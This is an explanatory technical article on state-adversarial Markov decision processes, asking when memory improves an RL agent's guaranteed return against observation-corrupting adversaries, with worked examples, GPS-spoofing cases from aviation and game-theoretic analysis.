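# Whether memory helps or harms agents whose observations an adversary can corrupt

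## Agents, corrupted observations and memory

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act in an environment. The agent usually can't access the state of the environment directly, so it relies on observations such as camera images or position readings. An adversary who can falsify those observations can make the agent act badly without changing the environment itself. An agent that keeps a record of its past can check a new observation against that record and discount it if it doesn't fit. But the record also stores false observations, which can keep affecting the agent's decisions after the attack has ended.

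Both effects occur in aircraft navigation, where no learning is involved. GPS spoofing means transmitting fake satellite signals that make a receiver compute a wrong position or time. OPSGROUP's *Technical Guide GPS Spoofing* (2024) counted 41,000 affected flights between 15 July and 15 August 2024. Many of these aircraft also carry an inertial reference system, which estimates position by measuring the aircraft's accelerations and turns and keeping a running sum of them from a known starting point. The sum drifts, but false signals cannot corrupt it in a self-contained unit, which takes no GPS input in flight. *Effects of Manipulated GNSS Signals on Aircraft and Mitigation Measures* (2025), from the international pilots' federation IFALPA, describes flight computers that continue from inertial data and the last known position when they lose the satellites. It also describes designs that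 give satellite data precedence, in which the computer can adopt a false position while a correct inertial one is available.

The GPS receiver has its own memory, which can prolong the effects of spoofing. It stores orbital data for each satellite, with a time stamp marking when the data expire. OPSGROUP's full workgroup report, posted by ICAO, the UN aviation agency, describes a case in which a spoofer broadcasts false orbital data stamped a few hours into the future. The aircraft leaves the area, the receiver picks up the real satellites overhead, and its position looks right again. An hour or more later, other satellites rise, and the receiver combines their genuine signals with the false orbits in its memory. It does not replace those orbits because their time stamp is later than the one the satellites are now broadcasting. The workgroup thought this a plausible explanation for the erratic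 recorded track of flight UAL83 from Delhi to Newark on 1 August 2024, but did not confirm it. The *Updated GNSS Interference Resource Guide* (2026) from the FAA, the US regulator, warns more generally that spoofing effects can outlast the spoofing.

### The state-adversarial Markov decision process

The usual model of an agent's task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. At each step the environment is in some state s and the agent takes an action a. The agent then receives a numerical reward R(s, a), and the environment moves to state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a). "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. The agent tries to maximise its expected discounted return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% as much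 as an immediate one. A policy π is the agent's rule for choosing actions. A random policy gives each action a probability.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, added to this model an adversary that changes what the agent observes but not the true state. They called the result a state-adversarial MDP (SA-MDP) and defined it as a tuple (S, A, B, R, p, γ), where S is the set of states, A is the set of actions, and R, p and γ keep their meanings. The new element, B, assigns to each state s a perturbation set B(s) of observations the adversary may show when the true state is s. These observations are themselves members of S, so every false observation describes a possible state and can't be identified as false by its format. B(s) usually contains states close to s, such as positions within a sensor's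 error bound. Without any limit, the adversary could show the same observation forever, and the agent would learn nothing about the true state from it.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the danger with a car that hits a wall because its GPS position is wrong. In a simplified version, the road has ten cells with a junction at cell 6. Turning at cell 6 gives a reward of 1, and turning anywhere else drives the car into a wall and gives a reward of −1. The adversary can shift the reported position by at most one cell.

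1. The true state is cell 5, and the adversary knows it.
2. The adversary picks a report from B(5) = {4, 5, 6}. It picks 6.
3. The agent receives "cell 6" and applies its policy, which is to turn at cell 6.
4. The environment applies "turn" to the true state, cell 5. The car hits the wall, the agent loses 1, and the next state follows from p(s′ | 5, turn).

The fourth step does not use the false 6, so an observation adversary does harm only by influencing the agent's choice of action. This distinguishes the SA-MDP from the robust MDP, where the worst case concerns the transition probabilities, and from the two-player Markov game, where an opponent's moves change the true state.

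### Policies and their memories

A memoryless, or Markovian, policy chooses its action from the current observation alone, so it responds to a report of "cell 6" with the same action probabilities whatever came before. A history-dependent policy may use everything the agent has observed and done up to time t, which is the sequence ŝ₀, a₀, ŝ₁, a₁, …, ŝₜ, where ŝ is a reported state and a is an action. If the car started in cell 1 and each "forward" moves it exactly one cell, then after four forward moves it is in cell 5, and a report of "cell 6" is false.

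Agents cannot store a separate response for each history. With ten possible observations and two actions, the number of histories can grow twentyfold per step and pass ten trillion after ten steps. Practical policies therefore compress the past. One way is to use a finite-state controller, which Kraske, Ho and colleagues (2026) analyse in *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations*. It has a finite set of memory nodes, an action for each node, and a rule that selects the next node based on the current node and the new observation.

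A recurrent policy does something similar with continuous numbers. It carries a vector, the hidden state, from step to step and computes each new hidden state from the old one and the latest input. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) uses a long short-term memory (LSTM) network in this way to encode the history of reported states and the agent's own actions.

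An LSTM regulates its memory with three gates, which are small learned functions that output values between 0 and 1. The memory proper is a vector called the cell state. For each entry, the forget gate sets how much of the old value survives and the input gate sets how much new content goes in:

new entry = forget × old entry + input × new content

The output gate then sets how much of the entry the rest of the network can use at this step. The cell state and its gated output together make up the hidden state, which the network carries forward. A forget gate that stays at 0.99 preserves about 37% of an old value after 100 steps, while one that stays at 0.5 leaves about 0.1% after ten. The gates compute their values from the current report and the previous output, so a false report can affect what the network erases as well as what it writes. During training, Zhang and colleagues traced errors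 back through at most 100 steps, so the network received no direct training signal for keeping an observation longer than that.

Frame stacking is a cruder device that feeds the last k observations into an otherwise memoryless network. Agents that play Atari games commonly get four frames, because a single frame of Pong shows the ball's position but not its velocity. A false observation drops out of the input after k steps regardless of its content, but the actions it caused have already had their effect. The stack usually doesn't include past actions, which matters for an agent under attack because they are the part of its history that an observation adversary cannot falsify.

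### Partial observability and belief

Unreliable observations are an old subject, and the standard model for them is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It adds to an MDP a set of observations and a table of probabilities O(o | s), the chance of observing o when the true state is s. From that table and its own record the agent can compute a belief, a probability distribution over the true state given everything it has observed and done. After action a and observation o, the new belief is

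b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′) · Σₛ p(s′ | s, a) b(s)

where ∝ means that the agent rescales the results so that they sum to 1. The sum on the right predicts where the action has led, and the factor O(o | s′) weighs each possibility by how well it accounts for the observation.

Suppose the car's wheels slip one time in ten, leaving it in the same cell when it tries to drive forward. Its sensor reports the true cell with probability 0.8 and each neighbouring cell with probability 0.1. If the car is certainly in cell 4 and drives forward, the prediction is 0.9 for cell 5 and 0.1 for cell 4. If the sensor then reports 5, the weights become 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 for cell 5 and 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 for cell 4, which puts the belief in cell 5 at about 98.6%. If it reports 6 instead, the belief in cell 5 rises to 100%, because this sensor never errs by two cells and the car therefore can't be in cell 4. The incorrect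 report is more informative here, provided the sensor's assumed error probabilities are correct.

In a POMDP, the belief contains everything in the history that is relevant to future decisions. Training may make a recurrent network's hidden state a rough substitute for the belief, but the network does not compute the belief explicitly, and its architecture does not guarantee that the hidden state will play this role.

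### Which parts of the record an adversary can write

In an SA-MDP, the adversary controls only the current report, which it must choose from B(s). It cannot change earlier reports or the agent's record of its own actions. *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues, 2026) makes this explicit by assuming perfect recall, meaning that each player's private history contains everything the player has observed and every action it has taken. The adversary also cannot corrupt the number of steps elapsed, because the agent can count them itself.

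The record of actions is accurate, but it is not independent of the attack, because the adversary influences which actions the agent takes. It also records commands rather than their effects. The car with slipping wheels has an accurate record of ordering "forward" four times, but it may not have moved four cells. An observation adversary cannot alter a counter inside the agent, but a clock set by an outside signal is another observation that it may be able to corrupt. According to the workgroup report that ICAO posted, spoofing has made aircraft clocks that take their time from GPS jump to dates in the past or well into the future, and air traffic datalinks that rely on those clocks have failed as a result.

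An agent could use its rewards as evidence about the true state, since the true state determines them, but in the game that Kaplowitz and colleagues solve, the agent does not see its rewards during play. The adversary observes the true state, the agent's actions and the reports it sends, so it can reconstruct the agent's whole record, while the agent cannot do the same for the adversary.

Compression makes reports and actions harder to separate. A full log keeps them in separate entries, so an agent that comes to distrust the reports can still rely on the actions. An LSTM mixes both into the same numbers at every step, and there may be no way to remove the reports afterward.

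### Noise, fixed adversaries and adaptive ones

Random noise falsifies observations at rates that do not depend on what would hurt the agent, and O(o | s) describes it completely.

A fixed adversary has an aim but always follows the same rule. Zhang and colleagues assumed in 2020 that the false report depends only on the current state and that this dependence does not change over time. They pointed out that many published attacks fit the assumption, because the networks involved are frozen at test time and so the same state always produces the same false report. If the rule is "always report one cell too far", a report of 5 means cell 4. An agent that assumes the noisy sensor described above is 98.6% sure of cell 5 and wrong every time, while an agent with the right table loses no information. Zhang and colleagues showed in 2021 that an agent facing a fixed adversary faces a POMDP in which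 the adversary's rule takes the place of O(o | s).

An adversary can be "adaptive" in two ways. It may vary its reports within an episode according to what has happened so far. Kraske and colleagues make this distinction for errors in a sensor model. In their "sticky" variant, the deviation depends only on state and action and stays the same at every step, while in the "non-sticky" variant it may depend on the history. (They limit how far the observation probabilities may move, whereas B(s) limits which observations may appear.) *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* (2024) treats the two variants as ends of a spectrum, from choices that are permanent to choices that nature, the imagined opponent, can remake at every step. An adversary may also adapt by choosing its rule in response to the agent's policy. The two kinds of adaptation are independent, so a rule that never changes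 during an episode can still be the worst possible rule for a particular agent.

An adversary that adapts within an episode can still be modelled in a POMDP if its rule is known, because the modeller can include the history in the state and write down observation probabilities for that larger state. This fails when the adversary chooses its rule in response to the agent's policy. Suppose the car's designer has learned that reports run one cell too far and has built that into the belief update. The adversary now switches to telling the truth. The car moves from cell 4 to cell 5 and receives "5", which it takes to mean that its wheels slipped and it is still in cell 4. From then on the belief lags one cell behind, each later report fits it perfectly, and the car turns at cell 7, into the wall. If the designer had chosen other observation probabilities, the adversary could have chosen a different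 rule to exploit them. Kaplowitz and colleagues make the general point that a POMDP needs fixed observation probabilities, whereas here the probabilities depend on the adversary's policy.

Most spoofing that airliners encounter is fixed from their point of view. Military units aim it at drones and other military targets, and OPSGROUP found no evidence of deliberate attacks on civil aircraft. Its guide does describe a targeted variant, in which the spoofer matches its signal to one receiver's position and speed, slowly raises the power until the receiver follows the fake signal, and then shifts the receiver's calculated position away from its true one.

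When an adversary can choose its rule after seeing the policy, the relevant measure of a policy is its guaranteed value, which is its expected return against the worst adversary that B(s) allows. A POMDP solver finds the policy with the highest return for one given table of observation probabilities. That policy's guaranteed value can be far lower, as happened at cell 7 to the car that relied on its correction.

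## When memory can help in principle

The guaranteed value of a memoryless policy is something one can compute, and Zhang and colleagues gave the method in 2020. In each true state s, the adversary picks the report from B(s) that leaves the agent worst off, counting the immediate reward and everything that follows from it:

V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) · [R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′)]

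Repeatedly applying the right-hand side to any initial guess for V converges to the guaranteed value from each state. The adversary's problem here is an ordinary MDP whose actions are the reports it may send. Every such MDP has an optimal memoryless policy, so an adversary gains nothing from memory when the agent has none.

Finding the best policy is harder than evaluating a given one. A deterministic policy always gives the same action for the same report, and in an ordinary MDP, some deterministic policy always does at least as well as a given random memoryless policy from every starting state. By Theorem 3 of the paper, this fails in some SA-MDPs. By Theorem 4, some SA-MDPs have no memoryless policy, random or not, that is best from every starting state. Neither theorem covers every SA-MDP or compares memoryless policies with history-dependent ones. Zhang and colleagues mention history-dependent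 policies only in a remark after the proofs, as a suggestion for later work.

### The three-state example

A single example proves both theorems. It has three states and two actions, and the adversary may report any state in place of any other.

| True state | A1 | A2 |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | stay, reward 0 | go to S2, reward 1 |
| S2 | stay, reward 1 | go to S3, reward 0 |
| S3 | stay, reward 1 | go to S1, reward 0 |

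In the transition list in the paper's appendix, A1 moves the agent between S2 and S3, which contradicts the values that Zhang and colleagues compute. The table above follows those values. Kaplowitz and colleagues read the example the same way when they reuse it.

In each state, one action gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0. With no adversary, the agent plays A2 in S1 and A1 elsewhere, and gets a reward of 1 at every step. With γ = 0.99, its discounted return is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 from any starting state. An adversary can reduce this policy's return to 0. When the agent is in S1, the adversary reports S2, so the agent plays A1 and stays there with no reward. When the agent is in S2 or S3, the adversary reports S1, so the agent plays A2 and moves to another state, again with no reward.

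There are eight deterministic memoryless policies. Six of them, including the ordinary optimum, give A1 for some reports and A2 for others. Since the adversary may send any report in any state, it can always draw out the action that doesn't pay, and all six secure 0. The remaining two ignore the report, as does a policy that tosses a fair coin at every step:

| Policy | From S1 | From S2 | From S3 |
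|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the six mixed policies | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always A1 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always A2 | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Fair coin | 50 | 50 | 50 |

No deterministic policy secures 50 from all three states, which proves Theorem 3. For Theorem 4, a policy that is best from every state would have to secure 100 from S2 and S3, because "always A1" does. The adversary can send any report in those states, so the policy would have to play A1 whatever the report. But then it would earn nothing from S1, where the coin earns 50.

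### What a record of actions is worth

Zhang and colleagues did not work out how much memory helps in this example, but it follows from the same rules. If the agent knows it starts in S1, it can play A2 once and then A1 forever. The first action gives a reward of 1 and moves the agent to S2, where every later action also gives 1, for a total of 100. The adversary can't interfere, because the plan doesn't use the reports.

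A memoryless agent that starts in S1 does much worse. The adversary can report "S1" at every step, and the agent must then play A1 with the same probability q each time. Treating other reports differently would only give the adversary more options, so the best memoryless policy uses one q throughout. The agent has to play A2 sometimes, or it will never leave S1. It should stop playing A2 once it has left, but it cannot tell that it has left. The best compromise is to play A2 about 10% of the time, which secures 60.7.

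Memory is worth less when the agent is less sure of its starting point:

| Starting state | Best memoryless policy | Best policy with memory |
|---|---|---|
| S1 for certain | 60.7 | 100 |
| S1 with probability 1/2, S2 and S3 with 1/4 each | 63.6 | 74.75 |
| Each with probability 1/3 | 66.7 | 66.7 |

The memoryless column rises only because S2 and S3 are easier places to start. In the middle row, the best plan is again to take A2 once and then A1 forever. The first step earns a reward with probability 1/2. It also shifts the most likely position from S1 to S2, so A1 earns a reward with probability 3/4 at every later step.

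In the last row, memory adds nothing. A1 leaves the state unchanged and A2 moves every state along by one, so if the three states are equally likely before an action, they are equally likely after it. If the adversary always reports "S1", the agent has no way to tell which state is more likely. At every step, A1 earns a reward with probability 2/3 and A2 with probability 1/3, whatever the agent has done before. No policy can average more than 2/3 per step, and "always A1" achieves this without memory.

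This assumes that the agent doesn't see its rewards. If it does, it can play A1 once and check the reward. A reward of 1 means that it is in S2 or S3 and should keep playing A1. A reward of 0 means that it is in S1 and should play A2 next, then A1 forever. This policy secures 99 from S1 and 100 from the other two states, an average of 99.7, compared with 66.7 before. It needs memory because it acts on an earlier reward, and it works because the adversary can't falsify that reward.

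Memory helps here only when the agent has some knowledge that the adversary did not supply, such as its starting point or a genuine reward. An agent that knows its starting point may not need observations at all. Kaplowitz and colleagues found this in the Atari game Freeway, in which a chicken crosses a busy road. From the game's default start, with 12 decisions of 30 frames each, an optimal agent could follow a fixed sequence of actions and ignore the screen. The researchers had to make the start uncertain before false observations could do harm.

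A plan of this kind needs only a step counter for memory. Other cases need more, and Kaplowitz and colleagues sketch one. It has two states in which opposite actions are rewarded, and the adversary can make either state look like the other. A third state, which the adversary can't disguise, always leads to the first. An agent that remembers having just been in the third state therefore knows it is now in the first, whatever it currently observes. If it visits the third state at unpredictable times, it can't work this out from a step counter and has to remember the observation itself.

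However, memory does not fix the failure in Theorem 4. The plan that secures 100 from S1 secures 99 from S2 and nothing from S3. Kaplowitz and colleagues proved that no history-dependent policy is best from every starting state in this example either.

### Why a fixed adversary makes the past useful

The case for memory is stronger when the adversary follows a fixed rule. The agent's task is then a POMDP whose observation probabilities are given by that rule (Zhang et al., 2021, Lemma 2). The best policy for a POMDP generally depends on history, because a single observation seldom determines the state.

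An agent doesn't always need memory to cope with corrupted observations. In the three-state example, the rule that made the ordinary optimal policy fail reports S2 in S1, and S1 in the other two states. An agent that knows this rule can play A2 when it sees "S2" and A1 when it sees "S1", and it earns 100 again without memory because the current report is enough to choose the right action. Memory becomes useful when the rule produces the same report in states that need different actions, because the agent can then tell those states apart only from earlier observations and actions.

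Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on a small gridworld. The agent walks from a starting cell to a target worth +1, past traps that give a reward of −1 each time it enters one. The adversary can shift the agent's reported position by one cell up, down, left or right. The ordinary optimal policy reaches the target without an adversary, but against the best adversary for that policy, the agent repeatedly walks into a trap and never reaches the target. Zhang and colleagues report its reward as minus infinity, which is the undiscounted total. With their discount factor of γ = 0.9, the discounted return can't fall below −10.

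They then held this adversary fixed and gave the resulting POMDP to SARSOP, a program that computes near-optimal POMDP policies. SARSOP produced a finite-state controller with eight memory states, which earned close to the perfect reward under the same attack.

An agent may fail because its neural network misreads a slightly altered input or because its policy is poorly suited to false observations. The gridworld agent used a table with an exact entry for every cell instead of a network, so its failure came entirely from its policy. Memory can fix this kind of failure, which is why Zhang and colleagues trained LSTM policies on larger tasks.

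But the eight-state controller faced only the adversary designed for the policy it replaced. Zhang and colleagues don't give its guaranteed value, which could be far lower, as it was for the car that corrected for a known error. The agent that undoes the relabelling in the three-state example has a guaranteed value of 0, because honest reports keep it in S1 forever.

McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*, study the full problem, in which the attacker responds to whatever defence the agent adopts. They conclude that the best defence generally depends on history, because the agent can't see the true state. They also note that even the fixed-attack version is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an algorithm that solves every instance in polynomial time. They call it unclear whether memoryless policies can guarantee as much as those that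 use history. The three-state example shows that they can't if the policy must also be the same at every step, since such a policy secures only 60.7 from S1, compared with 100 for one that uses history. A memoryless policy that may change with the step number would get the full 100 there.

### Confusions that do no harm

Some agents don't need memory even when an adversary can falsify their observations. In an experiment by McMahan and colleagues, an agent crosses a 10 × 10 grid with patches of lava, and the attacker can act only in two corner regions. The route that is optimal without an attacker passes through one of these regions. An agent that takes it earns 3 if nobody attacks and −100 if the attacker falsifies its position there. McMahan and colleagues computed a defence that takes the agent between the two regions without entering either, so the agent still earns 3 under the strongest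 attack. A longer memory could not improve on this, because 3 is also the most an agent can earn with no attacker present.

A more general argument against memory starts from the observation that a false report matters only if it changes what the agent ought to do. Let Q*(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, with no adversary. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*, define the intrinsic neighbourhood B*(s) as the states in B(s) that have the same best action under Q* as s. They assume that B*(s) = B(s) for every s, so the adversary can never make a state look like one with a different best action. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, build this condition into the model by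 defining the intrinsic state-adversarial MDP (ISA-MDP), an SA-MDP whose adversary must choose its reports from B*(s).

Under this condition the ordinary optimal policy is also the best policy against the worst adversary. It is deterministic, memoryless and best from every starting state, a combination that Theorem 4 rules out in general. Whatever the adversary reports, the policy chooses the action it would have chosen on seeing the true state, so the attack does not lower its value. The adversary can also report the true state, and no policy does better than the ordinary optimal one against truthful reports, so memory cannot raise the guaranteed value in an ISA-MDP.

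The two results don't conflict, because the condition fails in the three-state example. The right action is A2 in S1 and A1 in S2 and S3, so B*(S1) contains only S1, and B*(S2) and B*(S3) both equal {S2, S3}. An ISA-MDP adversary could only swap S2 with S3, which is harmless. The condition also fails for the car that must turn at cell 6 of its road. The damaging report was "cell 6" when the car was in cell 5, and an ISA-MDP adversary can't make that report because the two cells call for different actions.

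### How often the condition fails

Li and colleagues regard such failures as rare enough to neglect, and hold that the ISA-MDP applies wherever the SA-MDP does. They prove that every exceptional state lies within ε of either a tie, where two actions are equally good, or a point where Q* jumps. Here ε is the largest distance by which the adversary can move an observation. They add that ties rarely occur in complex tasks, and that the exceptional states therefore take up roughly ε^d of the state space, where d is the number of dimensions. This share would be very small for small ε and large d.

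The proof supports much less than this. In the appendix to the 2024 paper, Li and colleagues derive the ε^d bound for the case in which Q* is continuous and only finitely many states have tied best actions. Suppose the best action is A in one part of a connected state space and B in the other. If Q* is continuous, the advantage of A over B can't change sign without passing through zero, so tied states must separate the two parts. On a line, a few isolated points can separate them, but in two or more dimensions it takes a curve or a surface, which contains infinitely many states. The ε^d bound therefore covers tasks in two or more dimensions only if a single action is best everywhere, in which case the agent doesn't need observations.

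Where the best action varies, the exceptional states form a band along the boundary, and the size of the band is proportional to ε. In a unit square with a straight boundary down the middle and ε = 0.05, the band covers 10% of the area, whereas a disc of radius ε around a single tied point covers 0.8%. The band can cover a larger share of states in higher dimensions. For example, if a state consists of 100 numbers drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the best action depends on whether their average exceeds one half, and the adversary can shift each number by 0.05, then the adversary can push the observation across the boundary in about 92% of states.

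The share of states is a poor measure of the danger because every car that needs the junction has to drive through cells 5 and 6, however long the road is.

A better defence of Li and colleagues' position is that mistakes near a smooth boundary do little harm, because two actions that tie at some point have nearly equal values close by. If Q* changes by at most L per unit of distance, acting on a report that is off by ε loses at most 2Lε at each step and at most 2Lε/(1 − γ) over a whole run. This argument fails in tasks with sharp edges, such as walls, lava or a junction that the car can miss, where Q* jumps and an error of one cell can lose the entire return.

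Whether an attack leaves the right move unchanged also depends on the kind of observation. Li and colleagues draw much of their evidence from Atari games, where the adversary adds faint noise to the pixels. A slightly noisy frame of Pong still shows the ball in the same place, so the right move is the same. They trained agents to keep the largest error in their estimate of Q* small, and on four games the agents scored nearly the same with and without attack. But if an adversary shifts a reported position by one cell, the false report describes a different situation that could well be real, and the right move may differ. It is therefore reasonable to assume that the right move stays the same under faint pixel noise, but much less so with a spoofed GPS position.

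Even where a good memoryless policy exists, training may not find it. Li and colleagues proved by example that a network can match Q* closely on average and still leave the adversary a damaging false report in almost every state. Li, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tension between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, compared standard training with training against the strongest adversary on four simulated robots. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, standard training reached a return of 5,048 without attack and −213 under the worst of six attacks. Adversarial training reached 1,412 without attack and 1,079 under the worst attack. Across the four robots, it cut the return without attack by between 32% and 72%. Li, Lv and colleagues attribute this loss to the strongest adversary's effect on the search, which tends to get stuck at robust but mediocre policies.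 A memoryless agent's collapse under attack is therefore weak evidence that the task requires memory, since the agent's training may be at fault.

### A check to run before adding memory

The following steps need a model of the task, if only a rough one, and an honest estimate of B(s).

1. For each report, list every true state in which the adversary could send it. If one action is best in all of those states, and this holds for every report, a memoryless policy already achieves the unattacked optimum and memory can't raise the guaranteed value.
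2. If some report fails that test, work out what the confusion costs. For each state and each report possible there, take the value of the best action minus the value of the action the memoryless policy would choose, both measured by Q*. Call the largest such loss δ. No adversary can cost the policy more than δ/(1 − γ) in total, so memory can't be worth more than that either. In the three-state example δ is 1 and the limit is 100, which is exactly what the ordinary optimum loses.
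3. If that limit is too large to ignore, list what the agent knows that the adversary can't falsify, such as its starting point, the effects of its own actions, genuine rewards, or places the adversary can't disguise. Then find the best plan that uses only this knowledge and ignores the reports. An agent with memory can secure at least the value of that plan. If the plan beats the best memoryless policy, memory is worth at least the difference.

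The car fails the first step, because a report of "cell 5" can come from cell 4, 5 or 6, and only cell 6 calls for a turn. A memoryless policy can't guarantee a reward above 0, which it gets by never turning if driving on has no penalty. If an adversary reports "cell 5" in both cell 5 and cell 6, a memoryless policy is at least as likely to crash as to turn correctly. If the car starts in cell 1 and its wheels never slip, the plan "forward five times, then turn" earns 1 before discounting, whatever the reports. If the wheels slip one time in ten, the same plan gets the car to cell 6 only 59% of the time, and its expected reward falls to about 0.18.

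## What memory is worth when the adversary remembers too

Every memoryless policy is also a history-dependent policy that happens to ignore the past. An agent with memory can therefore copy the best memoryless policy, so its best guaranteed value can't be lower than that of an agent without memory, as long as both face the same adversaries. In symbols, if Π is the set of policies open to the agent and N is the set of possible adversaries, the best guaranteed value is

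max over π in Π of min over ν in N of V(π, ν)

where V(π, ν) is the agent's expected return. Adding policies to Π can raise this number but never lower it, and adding adversaries to N can lower it but never raise it. If an agent does worse after gaining memory, either the adversary has gained something too or the agent has switched to a worse policy than the one it could have kept.

Giving memory to both sides at once can't lower the guaranteed value either. An adversary gains nothing from memory when the agent has none, so a memoryless policy secures the same value whether or not the adversary remembers, and the agent can always fall back on that policy. (If the task has a fixed last step, the adversary may need to count steps, so the argument then requires the step number to be part of the state.)

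Similar results hold for information in general, although the proof takes more care. *Zero-Sum Games involving Teams against Teams* (2022) points out that being able to ignore information does not guarantee that having it is harmless, because the opponent may change its strategy once it knows what the player has learned. *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games* (2020) nevertheless proves that in a broad class of zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, extra information never has negative value for the player who receives it.

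Outside zero-sum games, extra information can hurt the player who has it. In *Value of information in noncooperative games*, Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues (2014) give the example of games with a first-mover advantage, where the second player is worse off for seeing the first player's move. This matters for attackers with their own aims, such as a thief who spoofs a delivery drone to make it land nearby. Memory still can't lower the drone's best guaranteed value, but it can lower what the drone earns against this thief, who may change plans after learning what the drone remembers.

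### How much the adversary has to remember

An adversary needs to remember only as much as the agent does. McMahan and colleagues show that attacking a policy with a limited memory is still an ordinary MDP, as it is for a memoryless policy, provided the attacker's state includes the history that the policy uses. For a finite-state controller, the attacker tracks the true state s and the controller's current memory node m, which it can work out from the reports and actions it sees. The guaranteed value then satisfies

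V(s, m) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | m, ŝ) · [R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′, m′)]

where m′ is the node that follows m after the report ŝ. The formula for a memoryless policy is the special case with a single node. The eight-state controller that Zhang and colleagues obtained for their gridworld would need only eight values per cell, so its guaranteed value would be easy to compute.

This evaluates a fixed policy. Choosing the best one is harder because the agent has to allow for an adversary that will remember whatever is useful against it.

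### A two-stage game

Kaplowitz and colleagues built a small game to measure the effect of the adversary's memory. The agent first goes left or right. Going left leads to the state Left or the state Middle, each with probability 1/2. Going right leads to Middle or Right, again with probability 1/2 each. The agent then receives a report, chooses to bet or pass, and the game ends. The formulas in the paper's appendix imply these payoffs:

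| True state | Bet | Pass |
|---|---|---|
| Left | −2 | 0 |
| Middle | 2 | −1 |
| Right | −2 | 0 |

(In the paper, the states are s1, s2 and s3, and the agent also has a third action, which gives the same reward as passing in Left and Middle and a reward of −2 in Right.) The adversary may report Left as "Left" or "Middle", Middle as "Middle" or "Right", and Right as "Right" or "Left".

Some reports reveal the true state to an agent that remembers which way it went. If it went right, it can't be in Left, and the adversary can't report Right as "Middle", so a report of "Middle" must be true. If it went left, a report of "Right" can only come from Middle. The agent can therefore toss a coin to choose its direction and bet only when the report proves that it is in Middle.

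Suppose the adversary has no memory and reports Middle as "Middle" with probability q and as "Right" otherwise. When the agent is in Middle, it gets its proof with probability q if it went right and 1 − q if it went left, which averages 1/2 for any q. The agent is in Middle half the time, so it wins 2 with probability 1/4, loses 1 with probability 1/4 and otherwise gets 0, for an expected reward of 0.25.

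An adversary that knows which way the agent went can withhold the proof every time. It reports Middle as "Right" after the agent goes right and as "Middle" after the agent goes left. The same policy now always passes, for an expected reward of −0.5. If the adversary also reports Right as "Right" and Left as "Middle", each direction produces only one possible report, so the agent learns nothing from it. The agent can then earn at most 0, by always betting.

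Always betting guarantees a payoff of 0 against every adversary and needs no memory. No memoryless policy can guarantee more. Let m be the lower of the probabilities with which the policy bets after observing "Middle" and after observing "Right". The adversary can limit its payoff to 3m − 1 in Middle and to −2m or less in the other possible state. The average is therefore at most (m − 1)/2, which is never above 0.

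| | Memoryless adversary | Adversary with memory |
|---|---|---|
| Agent without memory commits first | 0 | 0 |
| Agent with memory commits first | 0.25 | 0 |
| Adversary commits first, agent responds | 0.25 | 0 |

Kaplowitz and colleagues report a value of 0.25 without memory and 0 with memory on both sides. They conclude that the agent is strictly worse off against a history-dependent adversary, even if the agent can use history too. Their 0 is the guaranteed value in the second row for memory on both sides, and the other values in the first two rows follow from the payoffs. Their 0.25 comes from the bottom row, where the adversary must fix a memoryless rule before the agent chooses its policy. An agent that knows the rule can earn 0.25 without memory. For example, if the adversary reports Middle as "Middle" half the time, the agent can always go right and bet only when the report is "Middle".

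The drop from 0.25 to 0 is therefore what the adversary gains from its own memory. The agent's memory is worth 0.25 against a memoryless adversary and nothing against one that remembers, so it doesn't harm the agent in either case.

The adversary needs to remember only the agent's first action. Remembering past states wouldn't help it, because the agent reaches Middle from the same starting state whichever action it takes. An adversary that could falsify reports but couldn't see the agent's actions would do no better than a memoryless one, and the agent could still secure 0.25. No adversary can falsify the agent's record of its own actions, but in this game the record helps the agent only if the adversary can't see those actions.

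Memory can still hurt an agent here if its policy is badly chosen. An agent that waits for proof gets −0.5 against an adversary that remembers, while a memoryless agent that always bets gets 0. The first agent could also have always bet, but its designer prepared it for a weaker adversary.

### Equilibrium and the order of commitment

In a Nash equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing only its own policy. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows that a two-player zero-sum game has an equilibrium only if the order of commitment makes no difference, whatever the restrictions on the players' policies. The two-stage game therefore has no equilibrium when both sides are memoryless, because the agent gets 0 by committing first and 0.25 by committing second. By the same theorem, for any pair of memoryless policies, at least one side could gain 0.125 or more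 by switching to another memoryless policy.

Kaplowitz and colleagues nevertheless list a pair of memoryless policies as an equilibrium. Their agent goes right, bets when it observes "Middle", passes when it observes "Right" and takes the third action when it observes "Left". If the adversary switches to reporting Middle as "Right" and Right as "Left", this agent gets −1 in Middle and −2 in Right, an average of −1.5. Passing on "Left" would have raised the average to −0.5, which is still worse than always betting.

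Tewolde and colleagues use a penalty shoot-out to show how forgetting can destroy an equilibrium. The shooter picks a side before the whistle, forgets her choice, and picks again just before kicking. She can shoot successfully only if the two choices agree. If she always picks the same side, the goalkeeper can predict it, and if she picks at random both times, her choices often conflict. She can guarantee a payoff of only 0 if she commits first, but gets 1 if she can respond to a goalkeeper who has already committed. A shooter with a memory could toss one coin and stick to the result, making her both unpredictable and consistent.

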